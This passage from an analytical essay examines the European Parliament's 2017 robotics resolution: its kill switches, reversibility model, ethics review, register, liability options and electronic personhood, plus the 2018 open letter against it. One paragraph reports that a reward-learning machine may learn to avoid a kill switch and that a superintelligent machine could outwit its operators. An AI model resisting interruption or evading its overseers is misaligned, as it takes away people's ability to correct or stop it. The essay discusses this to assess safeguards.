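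In paragraph 12, the Parliament tried to make AI decisions easier to check. It said that it should always be possible to explain any AI-assisted decision that can substantially affect people's lives, and that it must always be possible to reduce the system's computations to a form humans can understand. Advanced robots should carry a "black box" that records data on every transaction, including the logic that contributed to the machine's decisions. Delvaux's draft did not include any of these requirements among its ethical principles.

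In 2017 engineers could not meet the second of these demands for many systems already in use. A neural network, the kind of program behind AlphaGo, produces its output through calculations with millions of numbers that nobody chose individually. A recorder could store all of these calculations without giving anyone an understandable reason for the output. The Parliament partly admitted this in its annex, which asks designers for tools that explain a robot's behaviour, "even if limited". Recorders would still help investigators find out what a machine sensed and did before an accident, but they would not help anyone stop the machine in time.

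The Employment Committee adopted an opinion drafted by Ádám Kósa of Hungary by 36 votes to 7, with 9 abstentions. Citing scientific studies, the opinion listed four obstacles to regulating AI. Developers can work out of regulators' sight, and their teams may be spread across organisations and countries. They may combine existing components whose joint effects become clear only afterwards. The finished system may be more opaque than earlier technologies. The Legal Affairs Committee adopted several of Kósa's paragraphs but not the one on these obstacles, which would have been hard to reconcile with its demand that an explanation should always be possible.

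### Long-term research, a register and an agency

Paragraph 7 comes closest to the preparation that Delvaux had called for in her warning. In her published draft, she asked the Commission for research programmes with a "mechanism for short-term verification of the outcomes", to find out what real risks and opportunities the spread of these technologies would bring. The committee changed this to research into "the possible long-term risks and opportunities" of robotics and AI. However, it had deleted the main long-term risk Delvaux had described. It also called for a structured public dialogue "as soon as possible", using the Employment Committee's wording.

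This is a request to the Commission and the member states, unlike paragraph 3. But the Parliament set no budget and specified no research question, so studies of job losses or care robots could meet the request as well as studies of loss of control. It singled out only one programme for more support, as the Industry Committee had wished: SPARC, a partnership between the Commission and the robotics industry.

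Paragraph 2 provides for an EU-wide register of advanced robots. The Parliament calls it "comprehensive" but wants it only "where relevant and necessary for specific categories", and leaves the criteria to the Commission. According to the annex, its purpose is traceability. An injured person could find out who was behind a robot and, if the Parliament's other ideas became law, which fund would pay. Parltrack's *Activities of Angel Dzhambazki related to 2015/2103(INL)* includes an amendment to postpone registration until robots had become sophisticated enough to need it. In the plenary debate, by contrast, Boni asked for the possibility to register "all artificial intelligence" and monitor it (European Parliament, 2017). Authorities could have used his version to learn which powerful systems existed, which they could not do with a register of robots for accident claims.

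The Parliament also considered a European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence. Delvaux's draft called for its creation, and Dzhambazki wanted to delete the proposal. In the final text, the Parliament asks the Commission to "consider" designating an agency. Regulators and outside experts would staff it. They would monitor how people use robots, identify good practice, recommend rules where appropriate and report to the Parliament every year. They would have expertise that few national authorities had in 2017, but the Parliament did not propose letting them inspect laboratories or halt projects. The Employment Committee had asked which areas might need restrictions or a ban on automation to protect safety and fundamental rights, but the resolution does not address that question.

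### The Charter on Robotics

The Charter on Robotics, which the Parliament annexed to the resolution, contains the most detailed material on control. It consists of a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. The engineers' code is voluntary. The Charter could gain legal force only through the Commission, which "should take into account" its principles when it proposes laws on robotics.

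Nevejans criticized other parts of the draft but approved of the Charter. In the study the European Parliament published in October 2016, she wrote that the major ethical principles for robotics should develop in harmony with Europe's humanist values, and that the Charter moved in this direction.

The code begins with four principles familiar from medical ethics: acting in people's interests, not harming them, respecting their free and informed choices, and sharing benefits fairly. It treats humans, not robots, as the responsible agents. Under the code, research funders should request a risk assessment with every application.

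The code describes a more technical safeguard, a "reversibility model", which specifies which of its actions a robot can undo and how. If a warehouse robot puts a box on the wrong shelf, the operator can order it to undo one or more steps to correct the mistake. The Parliament calls reversibility "a necessary condition of controllability". Strictly speaking this is wrong, since a driver can control a car without being able to undo a collision. It is more convincing as a design rule that robots must take more care with actions they cannot undo, such as cutting, crushing or dropping something.

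The provision that attracted the most press attention is in the designers' licence, which says designers should include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are consistent with reasonable design objectives. The qualification makes sense, because cutting the power to a surgical robot mid-operation, or to a car on a motorway, could be the most dangerous thing to do. Space Daily's *Robots need kill switches warn Euro MPs* turned this into a switch for shutting down a robot "at the smallest sign of danger". The article also quotes Delvaux telling the news site EurActiv that without such rules humanity could face an "apocalyptic scenario" of robots turning on their masters. Her language was much more lurid than in her recital I, and she credited a recommendation in a model licence with preventing the catastrophe.

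Designers should also make it possible to reconstruct a robot's decisions, make its behaviour predictable, and ensure that people can recognise it as a robot. Requiring predictability conflicts with recital AI, in which the Parliament justified new liability rules by saying that the next robots would learn in a "unique and unforeseeable manner". "Licence" is an odd name for this list, because the Parliament did not say who could issue or withdraw one.

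One item would work more like a real licence, since designers should obtain approval from a research ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment or involving people in its development. According to their code, these committees should be independent of the research and include technical, ethical and legal expertise as well as lay members. They should keep monitoring approved projects in proportion to the risk, and research that turns out to be unethical should stop. Hospitals and universities already had such committees for experiments on people, so robotics laboratories could have adopted the procedure quickly.

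### The study of cyber-physical systems

In recital W, the Parliament credits its Scientific Foresight Unit with helping to draw up the Charter. The unit works for the Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA) Panel, which commissions studies of new technology for members. In 2016 the panel published the study *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems*. *New study on the Ethics of Cyber-Physical Systems* (van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016) describes these systems as networked computers, robots and AI that interact with the physical world.

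The study covered seven areas, including safety and security. Michael Henshaw of Loughborough University and Joost van Barneveld of the consultancy Technopolis wrote a technical briefing on that area, which Van Woensel and McCormack (2016) used for *Will autonomous machines make us safer?*, a post on the Parliament's research blog. According to the abstract of *CPS for community security and safety* (2016), the project aimed to give insight into the ethical concerns and unintended effects that cyber-physical systems might bring by 2050.

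Delvaux's "few decades" fell largely within that period, so the researchers could have considered machines more capable than people. However, the stated aim does not mention superintelligence. European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs, introduces the work with the examples of washing machines that choose their own cycle, machines that check people into hotels or hospitals, and robots that mow lawns. These examples suggest a study of everyday automation, though they do not rule out a passage on superintelligence.

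The Environment Committee used the study's definition of cyber-physical systems almost unchanged, and the Internal Market Committee cited the study for an estimate that digital technology could add 1.25 trillion euros of value in European manufacturing in 2025. The plenary added a citation of the study and recital W, neither of which was in the Legal Affairs Committee's report.

### Ordinary robots and cleverer ones

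In paragraph 1 the Parliament asks the Commission for common definitions and lists the characteristics of a "smart robot". Such a robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings, adapts its behaviour to them and is not alive in the biological sense. The ability to learn is optional. The robot must also have "at least a minor physical support", which the committee softened from "a physical support" in Delvaux's draft. This must mean some kind of body, because every program would qualify if an ordinary computer counted as a support. AlphaGo would not qualify, because it had no body and a person placed its stones on the board.

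The Parliament still addresses software in parts of the resolution, mentioning AI in paragraphs 3, 7 and 12 and algorithms in recital Q. But it designed the register and the Charter for robots, so a program without a body would come under the general principles and escape most of the practical measures. Such a program might be the more likely source of the danger Delvaux warned about, because a system that outthinks people could do a great deal through computer networks or by persuading people to act for it.

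The time limit has a similar effect. In paragraph 51 the Parliament kept the draft's horizon of 10 to 15 years for the law it wanted, which runs to between 2027 and 2032. In recital P it said that AI could surpass human intellect "in the long-term". It did not say that the long term begins when those 10 to 15 years end, but the wording gave the Commission no reason to cover both periods in one law.

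Several of the safeguards also presuppose a machine less capable than its user. Users should be aware, under their licence, that a robot may have "perceptual, cognitive and actuation limitations". This is good advice for someone with a robot lawnmower, but it is of little use when the machine understands the situation better than its user does.

A kill switch has the same weakness. The International Business Times compared the Parliament's idea with a 2016 proposal by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for a "big red button" to interrupt a machine during a harmful sequence of actions. A machine that learns from rewards may learn to avoid the interruption because it reduces those rewards, so its training has to remove that incentive. The newspaper also cited Bostrom's view that a superintelligent machine could easily outwit its operators. A switch is useful as long as the machine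 cannot anticipate its use, and the Charter does not require that the machine not resist it.

Reversibility would still matter for a very capable system, perhaps more than for a robotic lawnmower, because people who discover a mistake late need to be able to recover from it. But under the Charter, the robot relies on its own model of what it can undo. If its operators understand less than it does, they have to trust that model for the actions they most need to check.

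Ethics review is more promising because it takes place while people can still decide whether to run the machine. The committee would ask the designers for evidence that the system was safe and refuse approval if the evidence was poor, without needing to outwit the system itself. However, the Parliament's rule requires approval only before designers test a robot in a real environment or involve people in its development. A company would therefore not need approval to train a program on its own servers, even if the program became more intelligent than its makers.

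## How electronic personhood was meant to work

The Parliament was vague about how people would keep control of very capable machines, but it gave some detail about who would pay when a robot caused unforeseen damage. Electronic personhood was the last of six options it asked the Commission to study. The other five dealt mostly with how to fund compensation, and electronic personhood makes little sense without them.

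### Damage without a culprit

The European Parliament argued in recitals Z to AI of the resolution that robots that learn and make "quasi-independent" decisions are harder to treat as simple tools of a manufacturer, an owner or a user. Existing law worked if a court could trace the robot's act to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it.

Suppose a delivery robot learns to save time by cutting through a workshop, where it knocks over a heater and starts a fire. The manufacturer had tested it thoroughly, the programmers had followed good practice, and the owner had installed every update. Nobody was careless, so a claim based on fault fails. A product liability claim may also fail because the robot's behaviour changed after the sale.

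The Parliament saw a similar difficulty with contracts. A machine might choose a supplier, negotiate a price and place an absurdly large order, and a court would have to decide whether the order binds the machine's owner. In recital AG the Parliament called the traditional rules "inapplicable" to such machines. This was an overstatement, because courts can treat the order as coming from the person who uses the machine, much as they treat a vending machine's sale as made by its operator.

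Delvaux's draft had drawn a more radical conclusion from the same facts. She called for rules on how a machine could itself be "partly or entirely" responsible for what it did, and she thought it more and more urgent to decide whether robots should have a legal status. The amendments that the European Parliament published in October 2016 moved away from this position. Comodini Cachia and her Polish colleague Tadeusz Zwiefka proposed asking whether the law needed new rules on the liability of the people involved when no one could trace the cause to a specific human. Lebreton proposed deleting the recital. Delvaux herself proposed dropping the part about legal status.

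Recital AB of the resolution closely follows the version by Comodini Cachia and Zwiefka. The committee also changed "robots' civil liability", in the draft's first paragraph on liability, to "civil liability for damage caused by robots". Both changes shifted the text's focus from the responsibility of machines to that of people. The Parliament nevertheless kept, in a recital, the question of whether robots needed their own legal category.

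### The options in paragraph 59

The first measure in paragraph 59 is compulsory insurance for particular kinds of robot, where necessary. Producers or owners would have to buy a policy, as car owners do, and the owner of the burnt workshop would claim from the insurer. Car insurance covers what human drivers do, but in paragraph 57 the Parliament wanted robot insurance to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. One policy might therefore have to cover a sensor maker, a software company and the robot's owner. In her draft, Delvaux had suggested a simpler duty on the producer to insure. That suggestion remains in the annex to the resolution but not in paragraph 57.

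A compensation fund would pay where there was no insurance cover. EU countries already have bodies that do this for victims of uninsured drivers. The Commission was to consider whether people should pay into the fund once, when they put a robot on the market, or at intervals during its lifetime. It was also to compare a single fund for all smart autonomous robots with a separate fund for each category.

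The third option, limited liability, would give people a reason to contribute. A manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid into the fund, or took out insurance jointly with the others, would owe no more than a set limit. Without that limit, a manufacturer could pay into the fund for years and still have to pay the remaining damages after a large accident.

Each robot would carry a registration number that linked it to its fund. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up the nature of the fund, the names and functions of the contributors, and the limit of the fund's liability for property damage.

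Electronic personhood would be in addition to these measures. The robot would owe the compensation, but because it has no money of its own, the insurance or the fund would have to pay. In *Regulating Robotics*, Palmerini describes the option as giving a robot legal personhood and an asset from which it can pay damages. She coordinated the RoboLaw project, whose guidelines had influenced Delvaux's working group. In her view, the financing of the asset would reflect the roles of producers, programmers and owners in the market, and the state might contribute for robots that met important social needs.

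Electronic personhood would simplify the workshop owner's claim. He would have to show that this robot caused the fire, but not whether its designer, trainer or owner was to blame. Compulsory insurance combined with strict liability could give him nearly the same advantage, because the law would name the person who had to pay and an insurer would cover that person. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, cited the rules on motor and aviation accidents to argue that the law can separate a victim's insurance protection from the question of liability without making robots legal persons. Electronic personhood would therefore matter mainly where the law held no human responsible.

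The Parliament left unclear how some of the options fit together. It wrote about "the link between a robot and its fund", as if each robot had its own, but it asked the Commission to choose between a fund for all robots and a fund for each category. After a serious accident, a fund covering every delivery robot in Europe could pay a large claim that would empty a single robot's fund.

### A request for a study

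Before proposing an important law, the Commission carries out an impact assessment, comparing the likely effects of different choices. In paragraph 59 the Parliament asked it to "explore, analyse and consider" the six options as part of that work. The vote gave no robot any legal status, and the Commission could have considered all six options and then rejected electronic personhood.

The annex shows that the Parliament wanted insurance and a fund more firmly than electronic personhood. It said that compulsory insurance "should be established" and that a fund should supplement it, but it did not mention electronic persons. Delvaux had also left them out of the annex to her May 2016 draft. She wanted the Commission to examine the idea but did not include it in the law she was requesting.

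Members of the Parliament wanted the Commission to consider the idea of electronic personhood, as Out-Law, the legal news service of the firm Pinsent Masons, reported. The Independent's January 2017 headline, *EU to vote on declaring robots to be 'electronic persons'*, could mislead readers into thinking that the Parliament was about to grant the status itself.

The version the Legal Affairs Committee sent to the full Parliament included a seventh option, a procedure for consumers to claim compensation collectively from the manufacturers of malfunctioning machines, but the full Parliament removed it. This option was more conventional than electronic personhood and might have been more useful to people with small losses, who rarely go to court alone.

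### Rights and earnings in the draft

Paragraph 31 of the draft report, which the European Parliament issued in May 2016, described a more ambitious kind of electronic person. Delvaux proposed a status "with specific rights and obligations", but she named no rights and only one obligation, which was to make good any damage.

Her proposal for the fund suggests what she meant. Besides compensating victims, it would allow financial operations "in the interests of the robot", such as investments, donations and payments for the robot's services. If the delivery robot earned €5 for its fund on each trip, it would bring in €500,000 after 100,000 trips. People would have to put in money at the start, but the robot's earnings could eventually cover the cost of its accidents, and the fund would give it something very close to property.

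The committee dropped both the rights and the earnings. Delvaux had changed her mind about the earnings by October 2016, when she proposed cutting that part of the paragraph, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*. Comodini Cachia also proposed cutting it. The members who settled the final wording left the sentence saying that the fund would "not only" guarantee compensation for uninsured damage, without the half that explained what else it would do.

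The committee also made electronic personhood a more distant prospect by adding the words "in the long run". Gènéthique's *European Parliament* (2017), an article on a French bioethics site that opposed the report, traces this wording to compromise amendment 47, one of 64 compromises that the committee adopted on 12 January 2017. The same compromise made the status less certain. Delvaux's draft would have applied electronic personality wherever robots made smart autonomous decisions or dealt independently with third parties, but the resolution refers only to "possibly" applying it in such cases. Comodini Cachia had asked for similar caution in an amendment, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Therese COMODINI CACHIA related to 2015/2103(INL)*, that refers to the "possibility" of creating a status.

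Removing the rights made the proposal less provocative but harder to understand. Anyone who has to pay damages needs to own something to pay with, and ownership is a right. The Parliament may have assumed that electronic persons would own their funds. If a fund belonged to somebody else, the robot would be a debtor in name only. In the European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*, Nevejans rejected robots as liable legal persons under either arrangement.

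### Autonomy and human responsibility

In the draft, the electronic person filled a gap in liability that Delvaux's own rule had created. Under paragraph 28, the liability of the people behind a robot would depend on the instructions they had given it and on its autonomy. The more a robot could learn and act for itself, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". If a court attributed 40 per cent of the delivery robot's behaviour to its instructions and 60 per cent to its own learning, on a literal reading people would owe about €40 of every €100 of damage. The robot was the obvious candidate to owe the other €60.

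In paragraph 56 of the resolution, the Parliament reversed this rule. The more autonomous a robot is and the longer its training, the more responsibility its trainer now bears. The Parliament added that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. Under this rule people owe the whole €100, which leaves nothing for the electronic person to pay. The status in paragraph 59 is therefore left over from an approach the Parliament had abandoned in paragraph 56, although "at least at the present stage" leaves room to return to it.

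One problem with the new rule is that the Parliament did not define a trainer. A company that trains factory robots can plan and insure for its responsibility, but an elderly man who shows his household robot where he keeps his medicines is also, in a sense, training it. He would bear more responsibility the better his robot was at learning, which is hard to justify when he understands so little of how it learns. The Parliament warned against confusing skills that a robot acquires through training with those it teaches itself, but did not say who should be responsible for the self-taught ones. The rule also applies only once someone has identified the responsible parties, and the Parliament had argued in recital AF that the existing rules would not make it possible to identify them.

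Delvaux's position on strict liability changed too. Her draft called for it "as a rule" in paragraph 27, and in recital P she suggested starting from whoever was best placed to insure, without naming that person. In October 2016 she proposed replacing the rule with a Commission evaluation to decide between strict liability and the risk management approach. Her wording became paragraph 53 of the resolution, and two explanatory paragraphs she drafted became paragraphs 54 and 55. Kallas had proposed removing strict liability from recital P, and the corresponding recital in the resolution does not mention it.

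Strict liability and risk management answer different questions, so it is odd to present them as alternatives. Strict liability determines whether the victim has to prove fault, and risk management determines who has to pay. A law could easily combine them by making the person best placed to reduce the risk strictly liable. After the workshop fire, this might be the manufacturer, who could have changed the software, or the robot's owner, who could have blocked the route. The Commission would still have had to choose between them.

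### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how much depended on these choices. The delivery robot has its own fund of €500,000 and no insurance. The fire destroys €800,000 of machinery in the workshop and injures a mechanic, whose losses come to €300,000, bringing the total damage to €1.1 million.

Paragraph 31 of the draft capped claims for property damage at the size of the fund but did not cap claims for other kinds of damage. The mechanic is therefore entitled to her full €300,000, while the workshop owner can claim at most €500,000 of his €800,000. Delvaux did not specify whether compensation for injuries would also come out of the fund, which could leave less for the owner.

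If the fund pays only for property damage, the owner gets all €500,000, and the mechanic has to recover her €300,000 from a liable person, such as the manufacturer. If the fund pays the mechanic first, she gets €300,000, the owner gets the remaining €200,000, and the manufacturer pays nothing beyond its earlier contributions. If they share the fund in proportion to their claims, the owner gets about €364,000 and the mechanic about €136,000, and the manufacturer owes her the remaining €164,000.

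Ordinary strict liability is simpler. The manufacturer, or whoever else the law names, owes the two victims the full €1.1 million, and they recover it as long as that person has the money or an insurer. This assumes a rule that covers all kinds of property. The Product Liability Directive of 1985 covers damage to property only if the property is for private use, and only above a threshold of €500, so the workshop owner would need a rule of national law to recover the loss of his machines.

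| Rule | Workshop owner receives | Mechanic receives | Who pays | Owner's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, fund pays for property only | €500,000 | €300,000 | Fund €500,000, liable person €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Draft, fund pays for injuries first | €200,000 | €300,000 | Fund €500,000 | €600,000 |
| Draft, victims share the fund | About €364,000 | €300,000 | Fund €500,000, liable person about €164,000 | About €436,000 |
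| Ordinary strict liability | €800,000 | €300,000 | Liable person or insurer | None |
| Resolution | Undecided | €300,000, if someone is liable | Undecided | Undecided |

The resolution protects a mechanic injured by a robot better than an owner whose property is damaged. In paragraph 52, the Parliament said that the future law should not restrict compensation merely because a non-human agent caused the damage, but it excluded damage to property. If the Commission followed this paragraph, it could not cap the mechanic's claim on the ground that a robot had injured her. To collect compensation, she would still need a liable person, a solvent fund or an insurer.

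The resolution left almost everything undecided for the owner of the workshop. The Parliament deleted the sentence that had tied property claims to the size of the fund. It kept the general idea of limited liability for contributors, and the register would still show a limit for property damage. The Commission could therefore have proposed a cap of €500,000, a higher or lower one, or none. Comodini Cachia had suggested that the people behind a robot could insure it jointly, with the policy setting the limit for property claims.

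The mechanic's position is also weaker than it looks if only the robot is responsible. Her claim has no legal limit, but if her injuries cost €700,000, she could collect only the €500,000 in the fund, because the robot has no other assets. In the draft, limited liability did not extend to injuries, so the manufacturer or the robot's owner would apparently have remained liable for the other €200,000. Neither Delvaux nor the Parliament said whether this liability would continue once the robot became an electronic person. This omission is more serious than the uncertainty about the cap, because the answer determines whether the new status would give victims an additional source of compensation or take one away.

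The size of the fund matters just as much, but neither text gives a figure or a method for calculating one. A business thinking of hiring the robot could check the limit in the public register and ask for extra insurance. The register would not help the workshop owner, who had no dealings with the robot before the accident.

### Companies, trustees and robots

Lawyers were already used to legal persons that are not human. A company can own property, make contracts and appear in court, and its shareholders normally risk only the money they have put in. If a woman invests €10,000 in a company that fails with debts of €1 million, its creditors normally cannot make her pay more. This protection makes people more willing to invest in risky ventures, but it also leaves others to bear some of the losses.

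The comparison between AI and companies was in circulation when Delvaux published her draft. Three weeks later, on 20 June 2016, the Future of Life Institute (2016) published an article suggesting that it might eventually make sense to recognise AI systems as separate legal entities. Designers, manufacturers and owners would then have limited liability, as they can through a company. The stated purpose was to unlock the full potential of AI, so the argument was about investment and did not depend on robots having feelings or interests.

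The legal scholar Andrea Bertolini read the resolution the same way. In Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* he called electronic personhood "purely functional", a legal tool equivalent to corporate personhood that would make some devices easier to register, insure and manage. The comparison works for assets and debts but less well for decisions, because a company has directors who act for it and can be personally liable, and neither version of paragraph 59 gave a robot anyone comparable.

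Bertolini thought electronic personhood would be especially useful for AI without a body, but the resolution's definition of a smart robot requires at least a minor physical support. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, objects to the term "robot trader" for software that buys and sells shares, because nothing about it is mechanical. Such software chooses whom to deal with and concludes contracts on its own, which is the behaviour that troubled the Parliament in recital AG. It fits the Parliament's reasons for a new status better than a robotic lawnmower does, but on a strict reading of the definition it could not become an electronic person.

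Solum (1992) combined legal personhood for AI with insurance 24 years before Delvaux's draft did. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, he asked whether an AI could become a legal person, and he acknowledged that the question was only theoretical because no existing program had the necessary capacities. According to *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, a later article in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, the first of his two thought experiments concerned what the law might require before an AI could serve as an independent trustee, managing property for another person's benefit. One difficulty was how the AI would pay compensation if it mismanaged the property. Solum suggested that it could take out insurance, which might cost less than insuring a human trustee.

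The term was in use in Europe by 2012, when Gunther, Loffler and colleagues presented *Issues of privacy and electronic personhood in robotics* at a robotics conference. At the end of that year euRobotics, a European coordination project, completed a suggestion for a green paper on legal issues in robotics. The Commission uses green papers to open consultations, and the project's lawyers proposed what this one might contain, including electronic personhood. A research centre at the University of Würzburg helped to develop the proposals, according to the AI and Robot Law Research Centre's *Suggestion for a green paper on the legal framework for robotics* (2013). Susanne Beck, one of the German lawyers in this circle, saw the electronic person as a way of bundling the responsibilities of the many people involved with a robot. Delvaux's combination of a fund, several contributors and a registration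 number would do the same.

The French technology lawyer Bensoussan cited the suggestion in *Et si les robots recevaient une personnalité morale ?* (2015), while Delvaux's working group was meeting. He argued that robots could not have the legal status of humans, should not count as things or animals, and needed a category of their own. Delvaux similarly asked in recital T of her draft whether robots were natural persons, legal persons, animals, objects or something new.

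Some of the lawyers who wrote about robots and liability in 2012 also expected machines to overtake people. Santosuosso, Boscarato and colleagues (2012) began *Robots, market and civil liability* with the singularity, which they defined as the point where artificial systems reach and exceed human capabilities and expected "in the course of a few decades", before turning to market standards and safety requirements. Two of them, Labruto and Leroux, also co-wrote the conference paper on electronic personhood. Delvaux gave nearly the same timescale when she warned about AI surpassing human intellect, and she too put the warning at the start of a text about liability. This may be a coincidence, but she could have found both the forecast and the electronic person in the same small body of legal writing.

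## The dispute over electronic personhood

The Parliament had received a detailed case against electronic personhood before it voted. In her October 2016 study for the Legal Affairs Committee, Nathalie Nevejans called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". In 2018 she wrote the open letter that became the best-known protest against the idea. Other critics were more concerned about who would benefit from granting machines personhood than about whether a machine could be a person.

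### Whether a machine can act in law

In the European Parliament study, Nevejans considered two reasons for treating something as a legal person. The first is that it resembles a human being. Campaigners for animal rights argue this way when they point out that some animals are conscious and can suffer. Delvaux had not claimed that robots were conscious, so she could not rely on this reason. The second is practical, and is the reason companies are treated as legal persons. Nevejans argued that legal personality works for a company only because human beings act for it, and that without them it is "a mere empty shell".

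She then argued that if a human acts for the robot, the electronic person is an elaborate legal device that achieves nothing, because the law could deal with the human directly. If no human does, the robot itself has to take part in legal life. Nevejans thought a machine without consciousness, feelings or a will could not do this, and certainly not within the 10 to 15 years that Delvaux's law was meant to cover.

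The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. A company whose sole owner is also its only director has a human behind it too, and it is still useful because its money is separate from the owner's. An electronic person with a human administrator could keep money separate in the same way. Nevejans answered that insurance, perhaps combined with a compensation fund, would do far more for victims. That may well be right, but it would only show that those tools work better, not that electronic persons are absurd.

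The second half depends on what taking part in legal life requires. If it requires a will, no machine in 2016 qualified. If it requires only that victims can sue the robot's fund and collect from it, the law could appoint someone to receive the court papers and defend the claim, which leads back to the first half.

Nevejans also asked which rights a robot would have. She imagined a robot refusing to cross a dangerous area, a farm robot demanding leave, and a care robot asking for a salary before it would look after an elderly person. She argued that nobody would buy such machines, so the status could destroy the market it was supposed to serve. These examples assume that a legal person has every right a human being has, but companies are legal persons and cannot marry or retire. The committee dropped the draft's reference to rights three months after the study, so this objection applies much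 more to the draft than to the resolution.

Her last objection was symbolic. She feared that calling a machine a person would blur the line between the living and the inert, and eventually reduce people to the rank of machines. That fear is hard to test, but it is easier to observe that the name drew press attention away from the rest of the report. According to Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), most press reports of the committee vote led with personhood, although the report had "much else to commend it".

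Nevejans proposed what she called vicarious liability for the robot, under which a human would always be liable for the damage. The programmer of an application would pay for damage the application caused, and the designer or producer would pay for damage caused by an error in the robot's algorithm. The user or owner would be liable for damage during use or while the robot was still learning. She also considered a robot that a company hires out to several shops in turn, where nobody can establish which shop taught it a harmful habit. The company would then pay unless it could show that someone else was responsible. A default rule like this deals with much of the uncertainty that electronic personhood was supposed to resolve.

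She warned that if the law had special rules for autonomous robots, almost every case might have to begin with an expert deciding whether the machine was autonomous enough, which would add cost and delay. She suggested applying the same rules to all robots. Electronic personhood would make this problem worse, because the Parliament had in mind "at least the most sophisticated" robots and gave no test of sophistication.

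### The open letter's three models

By early 2018 the Commission was preparing its first communication on AI, and Nevejans feared it would include legal personality for robots. Nevejans (2018) said in her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, that she had modelled the letter on one by Elon Musk. The number of signatories depends on the date of the count. Gizmodo reported 156 from 14 countries, the news agency Agence Europe counted 162 on 13 April 2018, and UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* gave 220. The signatories included roboticists such as Raja Chatila and Noel Sharkey, as well as lawyers, ethicists, doctors and business leaders. People who agreed with the letter signed it on a website, so the total shows that opposition was substantial but not how expert opinion was divided.

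The signatories first objected that the Parliament had wrongly assumed nobody could prove liability for damage by self-learning robots. They blamed this assumption on an exaggerated view of what robots could do, a superficial understanding of unpredictability, and science fiction. The Parliament had argued only that the existing rules would not always make it possible to identify who should pay. The signatories offered no technical evidence on that question, but two legal scholars, Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning, addressed it at a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018. According to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), they thought it was still possible to trace the human involvement in what a robot did.

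The letter then rejected three models for the new status.

The first was the natural person, meaning a human being. The signatories argued that a robot with this status would hold human rights, such as dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship, and that this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. Citizenship was a realistic example in April 2018, because Saudi Arabia had granted it to Sophia, a humanoid robot, six months earlier. But the Parliament had not proposed to treat robots as human beings, and said only that an electronic person would make good damage. European human rights law also doesn't reserve every right for humans. The first protocol to the Convention protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", and companies regularly rely on it. The sociologist James Hughes, quoted by Gizmodo, called the argument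 circular, since it amounts to saying that human rights for a robot would violate human rights. He accepted that robots of the time had no moral standing, but objected to ruling it out for all future robots. The signatories' argument is stronger if they meant that a robot's rights could conflict with people's, but they would have to show this for each right.

The second model was the company. The letter repeated Nevejans's argument that a company has human beings behind it to represent and direct it, and a robot does not. Bayern (2016) had already challenged this as a description of the law, at least in the United States. He argued that a computer program could act through a limited liability company and so, in practice, buy and sell property, sue and be sued. A founder would write an agreement binding the company to follow the program's decisions, and then leave the company. It is uncertain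 whether courts would accept a company with no human members. Even if they did, Bayern's argument would hardly reassure the signatories, because it suggests that what they feared might be possible without any new legal status.

The third model was the trust, an arrangement common in English-speaking countries in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. The signatories objected that trusts are complex, need specialist skills, would not settle who was liable, and would still need a human trustee as a last resort. Complexity is a weak reason, since banks and pension funds run large numbers of trusts. The liability objection is stronger, because a trust fund of €500,000 can pay claims up to that amount, but someone still has to decide who owes the rest. The objection to a human trustee is odd, because the signatories had also objected that the company model would leave no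 human behind the robot. Both complaints make sense as halves of Nevejans's dilemma, but most of the signatories wanted a human to be responsible, and a trust would provide one.

The argument as a whole also has a gap. Rejecting three existing models rules out electronic persons only if the new status has to follow one of them, and the Parliament had asked about a *specific* status for robots. The signatories would have had to show that no newly designed status could work, which is much harder.

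The press often credited the letter with a better argument than the ones it contained. MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) summarised the letter as a warning that personhood would let manufacturers avoid responsibility, but the text that UP' Magazine printed does not contain this warning. Kate Darling, a robot ethics specialist who had no part in the letter, made that argument to Gizmodo, saying the status "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers". She also doubted that unpredictable behaviour was a new problem, because a cat makes its own decisions and nobody holds it legally responsible.

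One signatory wrote on the RENFORCE Blog that the Utrecht seminar had persuaded her to sign, though her reasons were more modest than the letter's. She thought the Parliament should have studied the matter more thoroughly and drafted its clause more cautiously. She doubted whether anyone could say when a computer "takes decisions", since even the *Game of Life*, a simulation in which cells live or die by a few simple rules, might count. She also reported that Sybe de Vries, a specialist in EU law, had questioned whether the EU had the power to create such a status. The Parliament had named Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the internal market, as the basis for its directive. In 2006 the Court of Justice ruled that the EU had been right to use a different article to create the European Cooperative Society, because this was a new legal form and not a harmonisation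 of existing ones. That article requires all national governments to agree. If the same reasoning applied to electronic persons, a single government could have blocked them.

### Delvaux's answer

Delvaux replied in a press release on 13 April 2018, which Hansens reported for Agence Europe in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. She said the Parliament had never meant to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study what a legal status would imply. She thought the signatories had read only part of the report, which surprised her because some of them had contributed to it. She said she preferred the risk management approach in paragraph 53.

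Mady Delvaux, the rapporteur, was right about the text. The signatories described electronic personhood as a recommendation, but they quoted the clause without its opening words, which ask only for a study. Her account of her own position since October 2016 was also fair. However, her first draft had mentioned rights, so the critics had not invented them.

Her reply did not address the objections themselves. The signatories wrote to the Commission while it was deciding how to answer the Parliament's request for a study, which was the right time to argue that one of the options was bad. Her reply did show that the two sides differed little in practice, since making the person best placed to prevent a risk pay for it is close to what Nevejans had proposed.

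### Debtors with nothing to pay

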